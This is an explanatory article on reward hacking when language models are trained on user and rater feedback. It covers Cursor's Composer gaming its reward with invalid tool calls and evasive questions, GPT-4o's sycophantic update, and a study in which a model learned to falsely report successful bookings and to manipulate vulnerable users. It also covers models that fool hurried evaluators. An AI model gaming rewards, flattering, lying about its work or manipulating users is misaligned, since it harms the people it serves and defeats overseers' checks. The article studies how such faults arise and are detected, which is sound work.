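Cursor, which makes a programming tool, brings human reactions much closer to the training itself. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how the company trains its coding model, Composer, on what its users do. An online course from Daily Dose of DS dates their account to March 2026. Each cycle has four steps:

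1. Users work with the current checkpoint, and Cursor collects billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from their sessions.
2. Software turns the users' reactions into rewards.
3. Training adjusts the model's weights.
4. The team runs the new checkpoint through a set of tests and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse.

A cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the data come from the version of the model being trained, which avoids learning from stale experience. In a test that compared versions on real users, the measure of edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28 per cent, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent.

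Composer also learned to exploit the reward in at least two ways. It calls tools to do things like read a file or run a command, and the team originally threw away every training example with an invalid call. Training therefore discouraged failed edits but not invalid calls, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. The team now counts an invalid call as a bad result.

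In the other exploit, Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of the reward depends on its edits, so it can't lose points for code it hasn't written. The ball-throwing agent similarly stands still when the penalty for crossing the line is too large. Asking is often right when a request is ambiguous, so someone reading one conversation at a time might have approved of every question. The fault was easier to see in the overall rate of edits, which was falling. The team caught it through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the behaviour.

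Jackson and colleagues do not mention returning to an earlier checkpoint, so they appear to have edited the reward function and continued training. They also do not report how long Composer took to unlearn either habit. That time, called u in the earlier comparison, largely determines whether editing is quicker than restarting.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk with live users than in a simulation, but also easier to detect, because users have real work to do and notice when the model fails them. On this view, each exploit serves as a bug report. They acknowledge that the argument holds only if the reward captures what users want. It also assumes that users can tell when the model has served them badly. Programmers often can, because bad code tends to fail, but people who ask for advice may not find out for months.

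### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

OpenAI ran into this problem with ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. In April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people and also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Before release, the updated model did well in automated evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the experienced staff who talked to it explicitly reported sycophancy, but some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

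OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, so it had to weigh this vague unease against favorable measurements. It released the update because users had responded well. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to limit the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

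OpenAI later said the release was "the wrong call". Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, thought the company's biggest mistake was trusting the measurements over the testers. OpenAI now says it will block a release based on such qualitative judgements even when the measurements look good.

OpenAI's early explanation was that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, although each had looked beneficial separately. A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose the reward is a weighted average of the main signal and user ratings:

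$$r = (1-w)\,r_{\text{main}} + w\,r_{\text{users}}$$

Suppose the reward gives weight w to user feedback and 1 − w to the main signal. If a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than an honest one on the main signal and 2 points higher on user feedback, it gets the higher total reward once w exceeds one third. If w starts at zero and three changes each add 0.12, any two of them raise it to 0.24 and the honest answer still scores higher, but all three raise it to 0.36 and the flattering answer scores higher.

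The episode is good evidence that people can sense a fault that no test covers. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI should have acted on its testers' unease at the time, because the company does not say how often they had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well. The testers also saw only a finished candidate. If they had compared it with earlier checkpoints, they might have been able to say what was changing.

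### Models that learn which users to manipulate

User ratings can teach a model much worse habits than flattery. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small safety-trained model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on feedback from simulated users. In each round, they collected conversations with the latest version of the model, then trained it to produce more like the highest-rated ones and fewer like the lowest-rated ones.

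The researchers built situations in which a bad answer could please the user. In one, the model tried to book a restaurant or a ticket, but the booking system returned an error that the user could not see. Users rated the model badly when it admitted the failure, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, users wanted approval for a harmful habit such as taking drugs, and the model learned to encourage them. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued.

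Williams and colleagues then made only 2 per cent of the users in the second situation reward harmful encouragement. The model also saw notes on each user's character. It learned to give harmful encouragement to the vulnerable users and sensible advice to the rest. In one example, two users described the same angry outburst in the same words. The model praised the user described in the notes as "independent" for facing the problem, and offered to help find its causes. It told the user described as "gullible" that his wife and staff were to blame.

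A person who reads random conversations is unlikely to notice a fault this selective. If it appears in 2 per cent of conversations, someone who reads ten has only an 18 per cent chance of seeing it, and would need to read 149 to have a 95 per cent chance. Standard tests did not reveal it either. When 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored about the same as before training on two sycophancy benchmarks and one toxicity benchmark. A tester could have exposed the fault by giving the model pairs of identical requests with different notes, but would have had to guess which notes mattered.

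Automated safeguards helped only partly. The researchers used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead. When one user worried about reading subtitles at a film festival, the model agreed that they could be tiring and said a short film might be a better start. Mixing in ordinary safety training did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up three quarters of the data. It did improve the benchmark scores, so a developer who relied on them would have thought the model safer than it was.

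Language models played the users in all these experiments, and notes that describe a user as gullible are an unusually obvious cue. In follow-up tests where half the users were vulnerable, the model could also identify them from subtle differences in their first messages, though with slightly more difficulty. The study doesn't show how many real users would reward harmful advice. But if some users reward bad answers and the model can tell who they are, it earns the most reward by treating them differently.

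### Whether ordinary preference training teaches models to mislead

Paid raters should be harder to exploit, because the model usually knows nothing about the person who will judge its answer. But raters work quickly and can miss mistakes. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on such judgements makes a model better at the task or only more convincing.

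In one task, a model answered questions about long stories by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The researchers trained it with two reward models, one they had trained on general human preferences and one made for this task. In the other task, a model wrote programs and earned a reward if a program passed the problem's two simplest tests. This imitated the researchers' evaluators, who typically wrote only two or three simple tests.

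People then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which. The 35 who judged answers about stories had three minutes for each answer and could read the story. The ten students who judged programs had ten minutes for each. A false positive in the table is a wrong answer that the evaluator accepted.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Rise in false positives |
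|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 23.5 points |
| Stories, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 24.1 points |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 18.3 points |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases. After training, the models invented evidence for wrong answers to questions about stories and wrote incorrect programs that still passed every test the evaluators tried. Wen and colleagues concluded that misleading behaviour can emerge from standard training without anyone intending it.

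Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute that the training was standard. Carroll also co-led the study of simulated user feedback. All three accept that training on human approval gives models an incentive to mislead, but they object to this particular experiment. When they tried to build on its code, they noticed that their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, in about 98 per cent of answers.

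They found that the program had cut each story off after a few hundred tokens, although the stories averaged about 5,000. In 86 to 88 per cent of cases, the remaining text was not enough to answer the question. The reward models received none of the story. The model could therefore seldom find the right answer, and the reward could not favour it when it did, so almost all the model could learn was to sound convincing.

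Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, full stories and a newer language model, and had the model reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, the model learned to do little better than guess. The reward hacking did not return then, so the newer model or the step-by-step reasoning must also have made a difference.

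The original researchers replied that they limited the information deliberately, because real evaluators often can't check a long text. Chandna and colleagues point out that the original paper never mentions the missing stories. Their own evidence is also limited, because each run took eight high-end processors about three days and they could repeat only one of the three settings. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators. In the programming task, the cuts affected about a third of the problems, and Chandna and colleagues would be surprised if this explained most of the effect.

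Wen and colleagues' human results therefore still show that people in a hurry can become worse at judging a model as it trains, but they no longer show, at least for the stories, that this follows from ordinary RLHF. The more specific lesson is that a reward that cannot check an answer will favour answers that look right. CogEvol's screenshot judges had the same weakness until the team let a program press the buttons.

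The dispute also gives a reason to watch runs live. Wen and colleagues had not known that the model they released from before reinforcement learning already answered B in 88.5 per cent of cases. A simple count of its answers before the main training began would have shown that something was wrong.

### Whether automated reviewers can take over

People can read very little of what a model writes, so a natural next step is to have another model review the reward itself. Language models already design rewards for robots by observing the trained policies. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) applies a similar idea to a small language model that writes on-screen forms, such as one for changing a flight booking. A separate agent updates a database with what the user enters.

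The first version of the reward came from a language-model judge:

$$r = g\,\frac{0.35\,q_1 + 0.35\,q_2 + 0.15\,q_3 + 0.15\,q_4}{5}$$

The four q's are scores from 0 to 5. They measure whether the form works like a reference form, has all the same features, has correct code and suits the task. The factor g is 1 if the form passes basic checks, such as appearing on screen, and 0 otherwise.

This reward had two weaknesses. A form could look right and score well even though its controls could not submit the user's choice. Code that failed the basic checks scored zero, whether it was gibberish or nearly worked. The training method compares the scores of eight attempts at the same request, so the model learned nothing when all eight failed those checks.

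A system called Reward Auditor looks for such problems without human help:

1. A simulated user fills in forms from earlier training, the agent completes the task, and a program checks whether the database ends up exactly as it should.
2. Claude Opus 5 examines forms that scored well but failed, and forms that scored badly but worked.
3. It rewrites the judge's criteria and the scoring rules, then applies them to the same stored forms. Because the forms haven't changed, any difference in their scores must come from the new reward.

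The researchers revised the reward in two rounds and trained one policy on each of the three versions for 500 updates. Each policy started from the same checkpoint, so none had learned from an earlier version. The policy trained on the final version did best, completing 36.0 per cent of the test tasks on average, compared with 27.7 per cent before reinforcement learning. With only one policy per version, luck could account for part of the difference.

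*AdaptEvo* (2026) describes an automated version of edit and continue. It trained a model to moderate online posts, partly on a judge's scores for how well the model gathered evidence and applied the rules. After the first stage of training, nearly every attempt got full marks on some criteria, which therefore no longer separated good attempts from bad ones. The system replaced them with criteria that did, after allowing for random variation in the judge's scores, and the same policy continued training. Its accuracy at choosing the exact label rose by 2.8 points, but it had also had more training, so the contribution of the new criteria is unknown.

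The flight-booking auditor has an advantage over most reviewers because a program can check the final state of a database. Flattery has no equivalent check. Content moderation usually relies on human labels instead, and the four people who labelled each post for *AdaptEvo* disagreed on 20.9 per cent of the posts. The auditor also relies on a simulated user, so neither the reward nor the audit will detect the problem if real people misread a form that the simulated user understands.

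Automated judges also need checking. Under the CogEvol team's earlier instructions, the judge gave 91 per cent of one model's pages full marks for scientific correctness, which left training almost nothing to improve. With the team's stricter instructions, the rank correlation between the judge's scores and human ratings of 128 pages rose from 0.67 to 0.74. People rated a small sample to correct the judge, which then scored thousands of pages, too many for people to read.

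Bajaj (2026) argues in *Evaluation Blindness* that developers seldom run human evaluation during training. She says they often omit it or leave it until the final checkpoint, so the reward can keep rising while the answers get worse. She gives no figures for how common this is, but the CogEvol and GPT-4o cases fit the pattern because in both, people tested finished models.

Bajaj also separates faults that an available but unused check would catch from faults that no signal in the system can reveal. CogEvol's dead buttons belong to the first group. So does GPT-4o's sycophancy, because OpenAI was already researching related problems but had not included sycophancy tests in its release process. Her example of the second group is a bug in a popular training library that miscalculated one part of the updates while all the usual curves looked normal. A contributor found it by comparing the code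 with a published specification. Reading the model's answers would probably not have revealed the bug, and anyone who noticed a decline might have blamed the reward.

The time required does not alone explain why people check so late in training. A tester who spent five minutes on each of 24 pages at ten checkpoints would need 20 hours in total. At each checkpoint, the tester would almost certainly see a fault that affects a quarter of pages, but would have only a 38 per cent chance of seeing one that affects 2 per cent.
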